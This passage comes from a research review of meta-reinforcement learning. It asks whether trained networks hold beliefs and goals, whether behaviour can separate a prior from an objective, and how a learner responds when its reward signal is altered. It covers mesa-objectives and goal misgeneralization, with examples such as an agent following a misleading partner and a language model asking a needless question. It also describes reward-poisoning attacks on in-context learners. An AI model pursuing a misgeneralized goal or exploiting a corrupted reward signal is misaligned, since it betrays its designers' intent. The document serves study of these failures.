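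Alver and Precup tested what an RL² network's memory stores by replacing the memory with a task label. In their bandit, one lever always gave a reward and the other never did. A standard RL² network guessed on the first of ten pulls and then always chose the rewarding lever, for an average total reward of 9.5. They trained a second network whose memory they erased after every pull, but which received a label naming the task from the second pull on. It behaved the same way and earned the same total. The two kinds of network also performed alike in a corridor with a goal at one end or the other. Alver and Precup conclude that the memory acts as a belief about which task is present. However, almost any working memory would pass this test, because there were only two tasks and the evidence about which one was present was decisive.

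In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) repeated the simulation test on six classes of task, including a bandit whose levers' rewards change over time and a puzzle in which the agent can give up some reward to listen for a tiger before opening one of two doors. Standard RL² networks often achieved near-optimal returns while their internal states remained far from the minimal Bayesian ones.

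They compared these networks with a two-part design. The first part has a memory and learns only to predict the next observation and reward. The second has no memory and learns from reward which action to take given the first part's current belief. This design came close to the Bayes-optimal return in all six classes, and its states matched the Bayesian ones better than those of the other networks did. Near-optimal play on these tasks therefore needs only a belief and a fixed response to it, which is what the third view proposes. But the result doesn't show that an ordinary RL² network divides the work this way.

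One of the six classes was a version of the eleven-lever task, in which one lever's payout reveals which of the others has the highest payout. The network received this payout as a single number, whereas Wang and colleagues had given each value its own input unit. The standard network learned to pull the informative lever first but then failed to use the information consistently. An agent trying to maximize return has no reason to give up reward for information it will ignore. The behaviour looks more like two habits, of which training had established only the first, although a learner with the right goal and a poor memory could make the same mistake.

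### When training produces a fixed habit

Some of the networks in the bandit experiment by Lange and Sprekeler always took the safe lever and never tried the one whose average payoff $\mu$ varies around −1. This is the best policy if good levers are rare or too hard to recognize in time.

The uncertain lever is the better one in only about 2 percent of trials when the standard deviation $\sigma_p$ of $\mu$ is 0.5, and in 31 percent when $\sigma_p=2$.

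How long it takes to recognize one also depends on $\sigma_l$, the standard deviation of individual payouts around $\mu$. From their formula for the Bayesian estimate, it follows that after $n$ pulls with payouts $r_1,\dots,r_n$ the uncertain lever looks better than the safe one only if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i>\frac{\sigma_l^2}{\sigma_p^2}$$

With $\sigma_p=1$ and $\sigma_l=5$, the payouts must total more than 25. A lever with an average payoff of 1, which is better than about 98 percent of levers in the distribution, typically needs about 25 pulls to reach that total. In a trial of 20 pulls, even this lever would usually look bad until the end. A fixed habit can therefore be optimal even where adapting would bring a large benefit.

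Across 400 networks trained on different combinations of $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_l$, exploration stopped abruptly near the predicted boundary. Lange and Sprekeler also looked at how the activations changed during a trial. In a network that learned, the activations settled into one of two patterns, depending on which lever was better. A network that didn't learn settled into the same pattern regardless of which lever was better, so the rewards it received as inputs had no lasting effect on its memory.

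These networks are the clearest examples of what the third view describes. Their table has one entry, "pull the safe lever", and describing the return they pursue would not help us predict their behavior.

The split into explorers and non-explorers described earlier appeared only near the boundary. Away from it, all 1,000 networks behaved alike. Because the same training set-up can produce both kinds, Lange and Sprekeler warn against drawing conclusions from averages over many trained networks.

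The experiment supports the third view only for part of the range, however, since other settings produced networks that learned.

### Whether varied tasks favour goals

One reply to the third view is that networks trained on varied tasks are too small, and see too little data, to store a separate response to every history. In the bandit experiment by Wang and colleagues, a game of 100 pulls can produce about 4.4 million different sets of counts. The network trained on 20,000 games, or 2 million pulls, so at least half of these sets never came up in training. It still played new machines well with only 48 hidden units, so it must have learned something more compact than a table of counts.

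Ortega and colleagues show that if every history calls for a different response, the number of responses the network must learn grows exponentially with the length of the trial. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training tends to favour simple models, and that search can be a compact way to produce a complicated policy. A network that stores an objective and a procedure for pursuing it may need less room than one that stores every resulting action.

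But a compact mechanism need not involve search. The Bayes-optimal bandit player in Mikulik and colleagues' experiments uses Gittins indices, which are scores that each depend on only one lever's record. The player can use scores calculated in advance and pull whichever lever has the higher one. In a game of 20 pulls, one list of 210 scores covers every record that either lever can have, whereas the table of counts has 8,855 lines. The list is shorter because it treats the levers separately and alike, and the player does no planning during play. Similarly, the simpler predictor that Wurgaft and colleagues found in networks trained on many tasks is a statistical formula without a goal.

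The Gittins player also shows that it can be hard to tell whether a system is an optimizer. Its scores measure the reward expected from a lever, including the benefit of learning more about it. The player picks whichever of two possible outputs has the higher score, which comes close to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, even though it only looks up two numbers and compares them.

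### Looking for values and plans inside a network

Some researchers have searched trained networks for values and plans directly. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer Transformer with the method of Lee, Xie and colleagues, in which the network receives a record of exploration and learns to predict the optimal action. Some tasks used a five-by-five grid with a reward in an unknown place, and others used tree-shaped mazes. Ten random numbers represented each location, and the test environments used new numbers. On the grid, the network often went straight to the reward after encountering it once. In more than 60 percent of test runs, it took a shortcut that was not in the record, compared with 2 percent for a chance policy.

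Fang and Rajan first looked for value, meaning the discounted reward that the agent can expect from its present location. They trained linear decoders, which are simple formulas for estimating a quantity from a network's activations. In the tree mazes, the decoders recovered value only within two or three steps of the reward, which is too short to guide the agent through the maze. On the grid, the decoders recovered value well, but they did even better when value was defined by straight-line distance rather than by the available moves. Fang and Rajan take this to mean that the network had encoded the geometry of the grid, not the value of its locations.

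The researchers then tested whether the network planned a route when making a decision, which would require retrieving memories of the places along it. The network's choices depended mainly on memories from near its present location and near the reward. It could still choose correctly when the researchers blocked access to memories of the places in between.

The proposed mechanism differs between environments. On the grid, the network fits its memories into a map, computes the angle from its location to the reward, and moves in that direction. In the tree maze used for testing, only six of the 127 locations require a left or right turn, and all six lie on the path from the root to the reward. While processing its memories, the network seems to mark the locations on this path, working outwards from the reward. When it has to act, it checks whether its current location is marked and, if not,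 heads back towards the root.

A network like this doesn't fit the strictest version of the third view. The angle to the reward changes when the reward moves, and the network uses that angle to choose actions in unfamiliar environments, so it represents a goal in the ordinary sense, even though it seems to lack a usable estimate of return. The case against planning is also weaker for the tree maze than for the grid, because marking a path backwards from the reward, before a decision is needed, is a large part of planning.

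The results may not apply to networks trained to maximize return, because this network learned from examples of optimal actions. The detailed analysis covers only the best of five training runs, and Fang and Rajan accept that meta-learning could produce more conventional planning in other settings. The architecture does not rule out a more conventional learner either, since *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) argues that Transformers can improve a policy in their activations.

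### Whether a goal needs an explicit representation

Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a network that doesn't search by an explicitly represented objective has no mesa-objective. It may still do the same kind of harm as a network with the wrong objective. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines this kind of failure by behaviour. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if it performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. The system is capable of a task if a little tuning would make it perform well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, a system is capable of the intended goal but behaves consistently with a different one. Under this definition, the system needs neither an internal representation of a goal nor a desire to pursue it.

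One of their examples is an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside a bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced that bot with one that used a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it and accumulated penalties, even though it received those penalties as inputs. "Follow the partner" could be a goal that the network represents or merely a habit, and the penalties would be the same either way. A lookup table with enough entries to cover the new situation could also fail like this.

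The behavioural definition can attribute goals too easily. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic problems, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask for. When a new problem had no unknowns, the model often asked a needless question such as "What's 6?" before answering. Shah and colleagues describe its misgeneralized goal as asking at least one question first, but it would be just as accurate to say that the model continued the pattern of the examples. To limit such attributions, they look for cases in which the system does nearly as well as possible on some non-trivial task, though how demanding the task must be is a matter of judgement.

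The distinction between a goal and a habit still matters for predicting what a system will do. Suppose the misleading bot disappears behind a wall. If the agent represents the goal of staying with its partner and acts on it, it should go around the wall to look for the bot. If it has only learned to move towards a partner it can see, it should stop or wander. Shah and colleagues' definition covers both agents, since they behave alike while the bot is in sight.

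## Whether a prior and an objective can be told apart from behaviour

An agent's behaviour depends on both its beliefs and its goal. The three views differ on the learner's goal but mostly equate its prior with the distribution of training tasks. If the prior is also in question, behaviour is ambiguous in another way, because a different prior paired with a different goal can produce exactly the same choices after every history.

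### Exchanging probability for reward

Let $V_M(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in task $M$. The outer return is a weighted sum over tasks:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_M P(M)\,V_M(\pi)$$

Now pick a positive number $c(M)$ for each task. Multiply the utility of everything that happens in task $M$ by $c(M)$, divide the task's prior probability by $c(M)$, and rescale the new probabilities so that they add up to one:

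$$V'_M(\pi)=c(M)\,V_M(\pi),\qquad P'(M)=\frac{P(M)}{Z\,c(M)},\qquad Z=\sum_M\frac{P(M)}{c(M)}$$

Each $c(M)$ cancels in the new sum, leaving $J'(\pi)=J(\pi)/Z$. Since $Z$ is the same for every policy, the old and new versions rank all policies the same way and so have the same optimal policies.

The exchange also holds in the middle of a trial. By Bayes' rule, the new posterior after history $h$ is proportional to $P(M\mid h)/c(M)$, so the expected utility of an action $a$ becomes

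$$\sum_M P'(M\mid h)\,c(M)\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid M,h,a]=\frac{1}{Z_h}\sum_M P(M\mid h)\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid M,h,a],\qquad Z_h=\sum_M\frac{P(M\mid h)}{c(M)}$$

The factor $Z_h$ depends on the history but not on the next action, so the best action stays the same.

This step assumes that each history is exactly as probable under each task as before. The history includes the reward signal, so the signal must stay fixed when the utility changes. If payouts on one machine appeared in the network's input as 9 instead of 1, the first payout would identify that machine, and the learner would face an easier problem.

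Suppose there are two kinds of machine. On a left machine, the left lever pays 80 percent of the time and the right lever 20 percent. On a right machine, these probabilities are reversed. Every payout appears as 1 in the input. One learner gives both kinds a prior probability of 0.5 and values every payout at 1. Another gives left machines a prior of 0.9 and right machines 0.1, but values a payout at 1 on a left machine and at 9 on a right one. Both learners pull the left lever, and it doesn't pay.

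| After the loss | Equal priors, equal utilities | Priors 0.9 and 0.1, utilities 1 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a left machine | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Expected utility of the left lever | 0.32 | 1.11 |
| Expected utility of the right lever | 0.68 | 2.35 |

For both learners the right lever is worth 2.125 times as much as the left, so both switch to it. The learner with unequal priors switches even though it assigns a left machine more than twice the probability of a right one. An observer who assumed that payouts matter equally on every machine would wrongly infer that this learner has a 50–50 prior.

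Likewise, if a learner rarely acts as though it might be on a right machine, it may consider such machines improbable, or it may care little about payouts there. Showing the learner more evidence won't settle which, because each observation multiplies the odds between the machines by the same factor for both learners in the table. They therefore always make the same choices, even though their odds continue to differ by a factor of nine.

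The same ambiguity can arise in training because two different outer loops can have the same optimal weights. For example, one loop draws left machines nine times as often as right ones and counts payouts on both equally. The other draws them equally often but counts payouts on right machines at one ninth when it adjusts the weights, without changing the signal that the network receives. So even a designer who knows which loop produced the network can't assume that the network stores a task's frequency and importance separately.

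The simulation test of Mikulik and colleagues would not distinguish the two learners in the table either. A fixed conversion turns one learner's posterior into the other's, so any memory state that is a sufficient statistic for one is also a sufficient statistic for the other.

### Utilities that depend on the state

Decision theorists met this problem long before meta-learning. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, the person chooses as if maximizing expected utility. The theorem assigns the person a single probability for each possible state of the world and a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit.

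Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, explains that this uniqueness holds only if the utility of a consequence is the same in every state. Suppose someone won't pay much for a ticket that yields $100 if prices double. They may doubt that prices will double, or they may realize that $100 would then buy half as much. An agent's choices stay the same if we replace the probability $p(s)$ of each state $s$ with another probability $q(s)$ and multiply the utilities in that state by $p(s)/q(s)$. This is the exchange described above, with states in place of tasks. So every agent in Savage's theory could have the same uniform prior, even though their choices differ. Jacques Drèze raised the problem in 1961, and Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane argued it further in 1990. Stricter axioms of the same kind would not solve it, because they concern only preferences between acts.

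Behaviour may not even show which states the prior gives nonzero probability. A state with zero probability has no effect on an agent's choices, and neither does a state in which the agent values all consequences equally. So a learner that never adapts to a particular task may have given it zero prior probability, or may be indifferent to what happens in it.

Baccelli stresses that, within any one state that matters to the agent, preferences still determine how it ranks the consequences and the relative sizes of the differences between them. With the gambling machines, a full set of preferences could therefore show that the learner wants payouts on right machines, but not how much of its concern with right machines comes from thinking them probable and how much from valuing their payouts highly.

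Baccelli adds that probability and utility may both vary with the agent's act in ways that cancel out. For example, a learner making a single pull might overestimate by a quarter the chance that whichever lever it chooses will pay, and value each payout at four fifths of what an accurate learner would. The two would make the same choice.

*What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* explains that, by the complete class theorem from statistics, any admissible decision rule is Bayes-optimal for at least one pair of prior beliefs and cost function, and possibly for several. Admissibility is a weak requirement, met whenever no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The paper also replaces cost functions altogether with prior beliefs about how the world will change, so that an agent goes to a rewarding place because it expects to end up there. This would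 be an odd description of the bandit player, but we could not refute it from the player's choices alone.

The match between trained networks and Bayes-optimal agents is more informative than the theorem, because researchers chose the prior and the reward before the comparison. But the networks' behaviour also fits every other prior-reward pair that the exchange can produce from the chosen one.

### Rewards that fit the same policy

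Even if an observer knows how the environment works and what the agent believes about it, the agent's behaviour doesn't determine its reward function. Inferring the reward function in this setting is a problem in inverse reinforcement learning. A reward that is the same everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal; *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this example as common in earlier work. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, characterizes the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

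Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of data leave open. One harmless change, which researchers already knew, is potential shaping. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state and replaces the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

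Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel, except for the one that belongs to the starting state, which the agent cannot influence.

Much larger changes are possible if the observer has only an optimal policy to go on. Choose any number $\Psi(s)$ as the value of each state. Then set the rewards so that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,S')+\gamma\,\Psi(S')\big]\le\Psi(s)$$

with equality exactly when $a$ was already an optimal action in state $s$. Every other action can fall short by as much as one likes. An optimal policy therefore reveals which actions are best but not by what margin. If the observer sees only the states that the agent visits, the rewards elsewhere are almost unconstrained, except that they must not make it worthwhile to go there. The histories that a meta-trained policy never reaches are a similar blind spot.

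The leftover ambiguity matters most when the environment changes. Suppose a lever opens a red room or a blue room with equal probability. One agent values the red room at 1 and the blue room at 0, and another has the opposite values. Both value the lever at 0.5 and use it in the same way. If someone fixes the mechanism so that it always opens the red room, the lever is worth 1 to the first agent and 0 to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's outcome probabilities differ between two environments, a reward function can fit the original behaviour perfectly and still give that action any expected reward in the new environment. Their result requires that rewards can depend on the state that follows an action.

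An agent's beliefs can be just as hard to infer from its behaviour when the observer knows its objective. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximize a patient's average score, which also depends on blood pressure. They construct two causal models that the AI might be using. Both predict the same joint distribution of blood pressure and score for each treatment, with average scores of 0.4 for treatment 0 and 0.6 for treatment 1. If the AI then treats patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at the higher of its two levels, the scores become 0.2 and 0.8 under one model, so treatment 1 is still better. Under the other model they become 0.8 and 0.4, so the AI should switch to treatment 0.

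Bellot and colleagues assume the AI is "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the effects of its own decisions in the training environment. Even so, any preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 under the new drug between −0.4 and 0.8 is consistent with the training data. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one decision. This condition is easier to meet when the intervention sets a variable to a value that was already common in training.

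A meta-trained network can have all these ambiguities at once, since the observer doesn't know its prior over tasks, its model of each task, or its reward.

### Why forecasts reveal more than choices

The behaviour of a predictor is less ambiguous. Its excess loss over the mixture is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so any two predictors that reach the optimum make the same forecasts after every history that training can produce.

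How precisely those forecasts determine the prior depends on the length of the trial. In trials of three tosses, a predictor trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases gives heads a probability of 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two. A predictor trained on just two coins, with biases of about 0.211 and 0.789 in equal numbers, makes the same forecasts after every history, because the forecasts depend only on the average values of the bias, its square and its cube, which are the same for both sets of coins. Their forecasts would differ on a fourth toss, where after three heads the first predictor gives heads a probability of 0.80 and the second 0.78. As trials grow longer, fewer priors fit the forecasts, and for endless sequences of tosses only one does. If the coin could change during the trial, identifying the prior would require further conditions, for example that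 the coin changes slowly or that some observations clearly reveal which coin is in use.

A policy narrows down the prior much less than predictions do. In the earlier two-pull game, with lever B's payout rate drawn uniformly, trying B and switching to A only after a loss is optimal if A pays 55 percent of the time, or at any other rate between 1/3 and 5/9. If A's rate is known to be 0.55, the same choices are optimal for every Beta$(a,a)$ prior over B's rate with $a$ below about 1.17. A predictor of B's payouts would make a different forecast after a win for each of these priors.

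One might still hope to prove for actions what the divergence proves for forecasts, namely that only a policy with the right beliefs can come out best. A natural attempt starts from the policy-gradient method, which increases the log probability of each action in proportion to the return $Q(h,a)$ that the action is expected to bring. To copy the proof for prediction, one would have to show that the trained policy $\pi$ beats any alternative $p$ on this weighted score. After history $h$, the difference between them is

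$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\,Q(h,a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{p(a\mid h)}$$

The proof fails at this step because $Q$ can make the sum negative. Without $Q$, the sum would be a divergence, which is never negative. Suppose $\pi$ picks each of two levers half the time, and the levers' expected returns are 0.8 and 0.2. An alternative that picks them 80 and 20 percent of the time makes the sum about −0.10, so it beats $\pi$.

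Another flaw in the comparison is that it takes its actions from the policy it is meant to test. A policy that always pulls the same lever can't lose if that lever's expected return is positive, even if the other lever is better, because no alternative gives the chosen lever a higher probability. Winning the comparison is therefore not evidence that a policy is based on correct beliefs, or on any beliefs.

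The failure of this proof shows only that a return objective can't establish a trained network's beliefs in the way that log loss does. The network may still have beliefs. The Thompson sampler that comes from imitating an expert is an exception because its policy is trained with log loss. Its choice frequencies therefore reveal its beliefs in a way that a return-maximizing agent's choices do not.

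Under log loss, however, a change in the objective can also have the same effect as a change in the prior. If the outer loop counted errors on one kind of coin nine times as heavily as on another, the best predictor would give that coin nine times the weight in its mixture. Its forecasts would match those of a predictor trained with equal weights on data in which that coin was nine times as common.

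### Testing the learner with new goals

Giving the agent different goals can reveal its beliefs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that one can recover an environment's transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that pursues many different goals in it. Each goal offers a choice between two alternatives. For example, the agent must pull a lever 100 times, and its first action commits it to aiming for either at most $k$ payouts or more than $k$. An agent that wants to succeed picks the more probable alternative. If its choice switches as $k$ goes from 29 to 30, it is acting as if the lever pays about 30 percent of the time.

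Suppose that on every goal with up to $n$ successive steps the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. For a transition with probability $p$, the estimate $\hat p$ then satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $p=0.5$, $n=51$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.105. The method gives no useful bound for agents that are competent only at goals about the next step.

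Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the competence assumption, but the average error still shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. The second extension is relevant here because a meta-trained network never observes which task it faces. For agents that choose at random, Cifuentes requires $\delta$ below one half, because tossing a coin between the two alternatives already achieves at least half the best possible success rate. Agents may also be better at some goals than others, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) studies whether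 skill at sets of goals that depend on only one transition reveals the agent's model of that transition.

The theorem is about the true dynamics, but a prior is part of the learner's own beliefs. Richens and colleagues show that the same method recovers the agent's subjective model if the agent is nearly optimal according to that model. The observer then has to assume that the agent has such a model and acts consistently on it.

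All these results also assume that the agent adopts the goal it is given. A network such as Wang and colleagues' has no separate input for goals, so the experimenter would have to convey a new goal through the reward signal. The network would treat that signal as defining its goal only if the inferred-reward view is correct.

### Bets with a common prize

The choice between two alternatives separates belief from utility because we assume that success is worth the same to the agent whichever alternative it picks. A bet relies on the same assumption. We could offer the learner with unequal priors from the table a prize for guessing the kind of machine. If the prize is worth 1 to it on either kind, it values a bet on a left machine at 0.9 and a bet on a right machine at 0.1, so it bets left. The learner with equal priors is indifferent between the two bets.

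But if the first of these learners values the prize as it values payouts, at 9 on a right machine, both bets are worth 0.9 to it and it is also indifferent. Testing whether the prize has the same value everywhere would require another prize whose value is already known to be constant. Seidenfeld and colleagues, quoted by Baccelli, conclude that state-independent utility "cannot be explicated in the language of bets".

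Adding bets to the training tasks is also not enough to tell the prior from the objective. An outer loop that counts all rewards on right machines at one ninth would count winnings from bets there at one ninth too. The designer would have to exempt the bets from this scaling, and the network might then learn to bet well without using the same probabilities elsewhere.

### Varying the dynamics and the horizon

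In inverse reinforcement learning, watching the same agent in several environments helps to identify its reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider agents that maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness in their choices. Such an agent picks an action less often the worse it is, so its choice frequencies show how much better one action is than another, information that a policy maximizing reward alone would not give. An observer can recover the reward up to a constant if they see the agent act on the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments.

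In the earlier example with the red and blue rooms, a second environment in which the lever favours the red room would show which room the agent values. This method requires that the agent's reward stay the same across environments, that the agent know the new dynamics, and that the observer know how the agent's choices depend on its values. A meta-trained network may not know the new dynamics if they fall outside the support of its training distribution, so a wrong choice may come from a wrong belief about the dynamics instead of an unexpected goal.

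Varying the dynamics or horizon of a task will not separate the prior from the utility, because the derivation holds for any dynamics and any horizon. As long as the learner still values everything on right machines nine times as highly, each new version of the game has the same ambiguity.

### Looking inside the network

If a network also forecasts its observations, the forecasts may separate belief from utility. After the loss on the left lever, both learners would choose the right lever, but the one with equal priors would forecast a 32 percent chance that the left lever pays on the next pull, and the one with unequal priors would forecast 62 percent. This comparison works only if the forecasts and the choices depend on the same belief. They do in the two-part design of Kuo and colleagues, because the policy receives the belief that the predictive part has learned. In an ordinary network,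 an experimenter who trains a new output layer to forecast payouts may only be teaching that layer the true frequencies.

An estimate of future return could also distinguish the two learners. The one with equal priors expects 0.68 from its next pull whether or not the left lever has just paid. The other expects 0.83 after a win and 2.35 after a loss, because a loss makes a right machine more probable and it values payouts more on that machine. However, the layer that estimates return in an RL² network is trained to fit the outer loop's reward, so its output may not measure what the learner itself values.

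An experimenter can test whether the choices depend on a belief by altering the activations that seem to encode it, for example to raise the odds of a right machine ninefold. If the network uses the altered quantity as a belief, its forecasts should change along with its choices. If only the choices change, the activations may instead encode how much payouts on right machines matter, or a mixture of belief and importance that only the policy uses.

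This test also assumes that the change affects one quantity and leaves the rest of the computation intact. When an agent's behaviour adapts consistently to a change in its internal representation, researchers usually take this as evidence of a world model. Richens and colleagues warn that this reasoning is circular, because expecting consistent adaptation is already close to assuming that the agent has a causal model of the world.

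## What the learner does when its reward signal is altered or missing

An experimenter can also try to separate the learner's beliefs from its goal by changing the reward signal it receives and leaving the network alone. In the standard set-up, the payout $r_t$ that trains the weights equals the number $s_t$ that enters the network at every step. A learner that tries to maximize $s_t$ therefore acts just like one that tries to win payouts and uses $s_t$ as evidence of where to find them. Once $s_t$ and $r_t$ differ, an action can raise the total $\sum_t s_t$ while lowering $\sum_t r_t$.

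If the learner pursues the reward of the task it infers, it should treat the signal only as evidence and discount it when other evidence suggests that it is wrong. If the learner pursues the return it was trained on, it should also discount a false signal, provided that "return" means the payouts that the outer loop counted. If "return" instead means the numbers that the network received, the learner should keep collecting high numbers even when all its other evidence suggests that they are false. The outer-return view predicts different behaviour from the inferred-reward view only under this second meaning.

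### A meter that may be wrong

Suppose a gambling machine has three levers and a meter that displays 1 after a payout and 0 otherwise. The network receives only the meter reading. Either the left lever always pays and the right one never does, or the reverse, with equal probability. The middle lever never pays. On a fraction $\varphi < 1/2$ of machines, the meter is reversed for the whole trial, so it displays 0 after a payout and 1 otherwise.

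Pulling only the left and right levers cannot reveal whether the meter is reversed. If the meter reads 1 for the left lever and 0 for the right, either the left lever gives the reward and the meter works, or the right lever gives the reward and the meter is reversed. Pulling the middle lever shows which is true, because the meter reads 1 there only if it is reversed.

A learner that trusts the meter finds the outer lever that displays 1 and stays with it. Over $n$ pulls, its expected payout is $\tfrac12+(n-1)(1-\varphi)$. A learner that pulls the middle lever first gives up one pull but then knows how to read the meter, and its expected payout is $\tfrac12+(n-2)$. Testing the meter is better when

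$$\varphi\,(n-1)>1$$

If one meter in ten is reversed, testing is worthwhile in trials of more than 11 pulls. For trials of 20 pulls, the averages are:

| Strategy | Total on the meter | Total payout |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the meter | 19.5 | 17.6 |
| Test the meter first | 16.8 | 18.5 |

An outer loop that trains on payouts favours a learner that tests the meter and, if the meter is reversed, then pulls the lever that displays 0. Training on meter readings instead favours a learner that assumes the meter is correct. The designer therefore needs an independent record of the payouts, but only during training, to get a learner that tests the meter.

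If every meter in training works, the Bayes-optimal learner never tests one, because a test would only waste a pull. Given a machine with a reversed meter, it settles on the lever that never pays and averages 0.5 wins in 20 pulls. A learner whose only goal was high readings, not payouts, would do the same. But the Bayes-optimal learner may have payouts as its goal and be wrong only about the meter, since its prior gives reversed meters zero probability. An altered signal therefore separates the two goals only if the learner also has evidence that the signal is false and a prior that allows for false signals.

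Faults that affect single readings call for a milder response. Suppose that each reading from the earlier machines, on which one lever pays 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, has a 40 percent chance of being flipped. A reading of 1 from the left lever then has probability $0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4=0.56$ on a left machine and 0.44 on a right one. It multiplies the odds that the machine is a left one by about 1.3, whereas a reliable reading would multiply them by 4. The learner needs about six such readings in a row to learn as much as it would from one reliable reading.

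### Networks trained on corrupted rewards

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, trained networks on corrupted rewards. They started from the method of Lee and colleagues, which trains a Transformer to predict optimal actions. Each bandit had five levers with average payoffs between 0 and 1, and a trial lasted 500 pulls. On 40 percent of the pulls, an attacker added a fixed amount, different for each lever, to the reward the network received. The attackers learned which amounts, within a size limit, would most reduce the network's true payoff. Meanwhile, the network learned to use the corrupted record of its past pulls to predict which lever was truly best.

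The table shows the average regret, measured in true payoffs. The trained attack learned to mislead the network trained only on clean rewards.

| Learner | Trained attack | Random shifts | Clean signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on clean rewards | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Network also trained on corrupted rewards | 24.8 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Thompson sampling, designed by hand | 97.7 | 34.2 | 8.7 |

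Training on corrupted rewards cut regret under attack by more than half but made performance slightly worse when the reward signal was accurate. It did not help against random shifts, and the retrained network did worse against those than against attackers that had learned to mislead it. This suggests that the network learned how the attackers in its training typically behave, rather than learning to discount its reward signal in general.

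Sasnauskas and colleagues interpret the network as sampling from a "corrected" posterior that accounts for how the signal is corrupted. They also think some corruption is ineffective because it would imply a machine that is implausible under the prior over tasks. In another bandit, ten levers shared underlying features, so one lever's payoff carried information about the others. Training on corrupted rewards in this bandit reduced regret under attack from 71.4 to 2.5.

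The protection depended on the kind of attack. The regret of a network trained only against fixed attacks rose to 88.1 when the attacker could adapt to the network's behaviour during the trial. Training against adaptive attackers lowered this regret to 37.1, but the resulting network had a regret of 21.3 on clean signals. A similar trade-off appeared in a grid world with two goals, worth 1 and 2. Training on corrupted rewards raised the average return under attack from 143.5 to 267.5 but lowered it on clean signals from 306.8 to 267.4.

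These networks learned to use the reward signal as evidence about something else, as a learner does under the inferred-reward view. However, their training examples always contained the truly optimal action, so they never had an incentive to collect high readings. A fixed rule that ignored readings typical of an attack might also explain much of the improvement.

### When no reward arrives

A learner's behavior without a reward signal depends partly on the input that replaces the signal. If the input drops to zero, a bandit player trained on ordinary payouts will treat the zeros as losses and switch back and forth between the levers, since every zero lowers its estimate for the lever it has just tried. If the signal had sometimes failed during training, with a warning light each time, the player could ignore those zeros and stay with the lever that has the highest estimate.

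Deleting the reward signal gives the network an input it never received in training, so its response may be unrelated to its goal. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) examined networks that predict sequences of choices and found that removing the reward entries changed a Transformer's predictions even where the reference policy gave reward no weight.

In some tasks, a learner can do without rewards because other observations identify the task. *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Ada and Ugur, 2025) presents a method that uses rewards in training but not at test time. It infers how the environment works from a single attempt, for example when an unknown bias affects the angle sensor of a pole-balancing system. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, many methods for this setting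 remove rewards from the inner loop. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) replaces rewards with preference data both during and after training, so its Transformer must infer which actions are worth taking without numerical rewards.

Fang and Rajan also removed the rewards from their Transformer's record of exploration. On the grid, the network's internal map of the locations hardly changed, so it did not need reward to learn the layout. In the tree mazes, its representations depended more on reward. These are measurements of the network's activations. Without a reward in the record, the network had no evidence of where to go.

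Leike's *What is inner alignment?* describes bandits that hide the reward from the inner learner by design. They return an observation $o$, while the outer loop trains on a reward $r=f(o)$. Leike calls this set-up "rewardless" meta-reinforcement learning. The function $f$ is the same for every machine, so the network can store an approximation of it in its weights, but it has to learn what the levers produce separately for each machine.

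The approximation can be exact in training and wrong elsewhere. Suppose $o$ is a single number, a temperature, and the reward is

$$f(o)=20-|o-20|$$

so that 20 degrees is best. If no lever in training ever produces more than 20 degrees, then $f(o)=o$ throughout training. A network that has learned "warmer is better" scores exactly as well as one that has learned $f$. Now both networks get a machine whose left lever produces 22 degrees and whose right lever produces 35. Under $f$ these are worth 18 and 5. The network that learned $f$ tries both levers and settles on the left one, while the other network tries both and settles on the right. It has learned correctly what each lever does, but it judges the results by the wrong standard.

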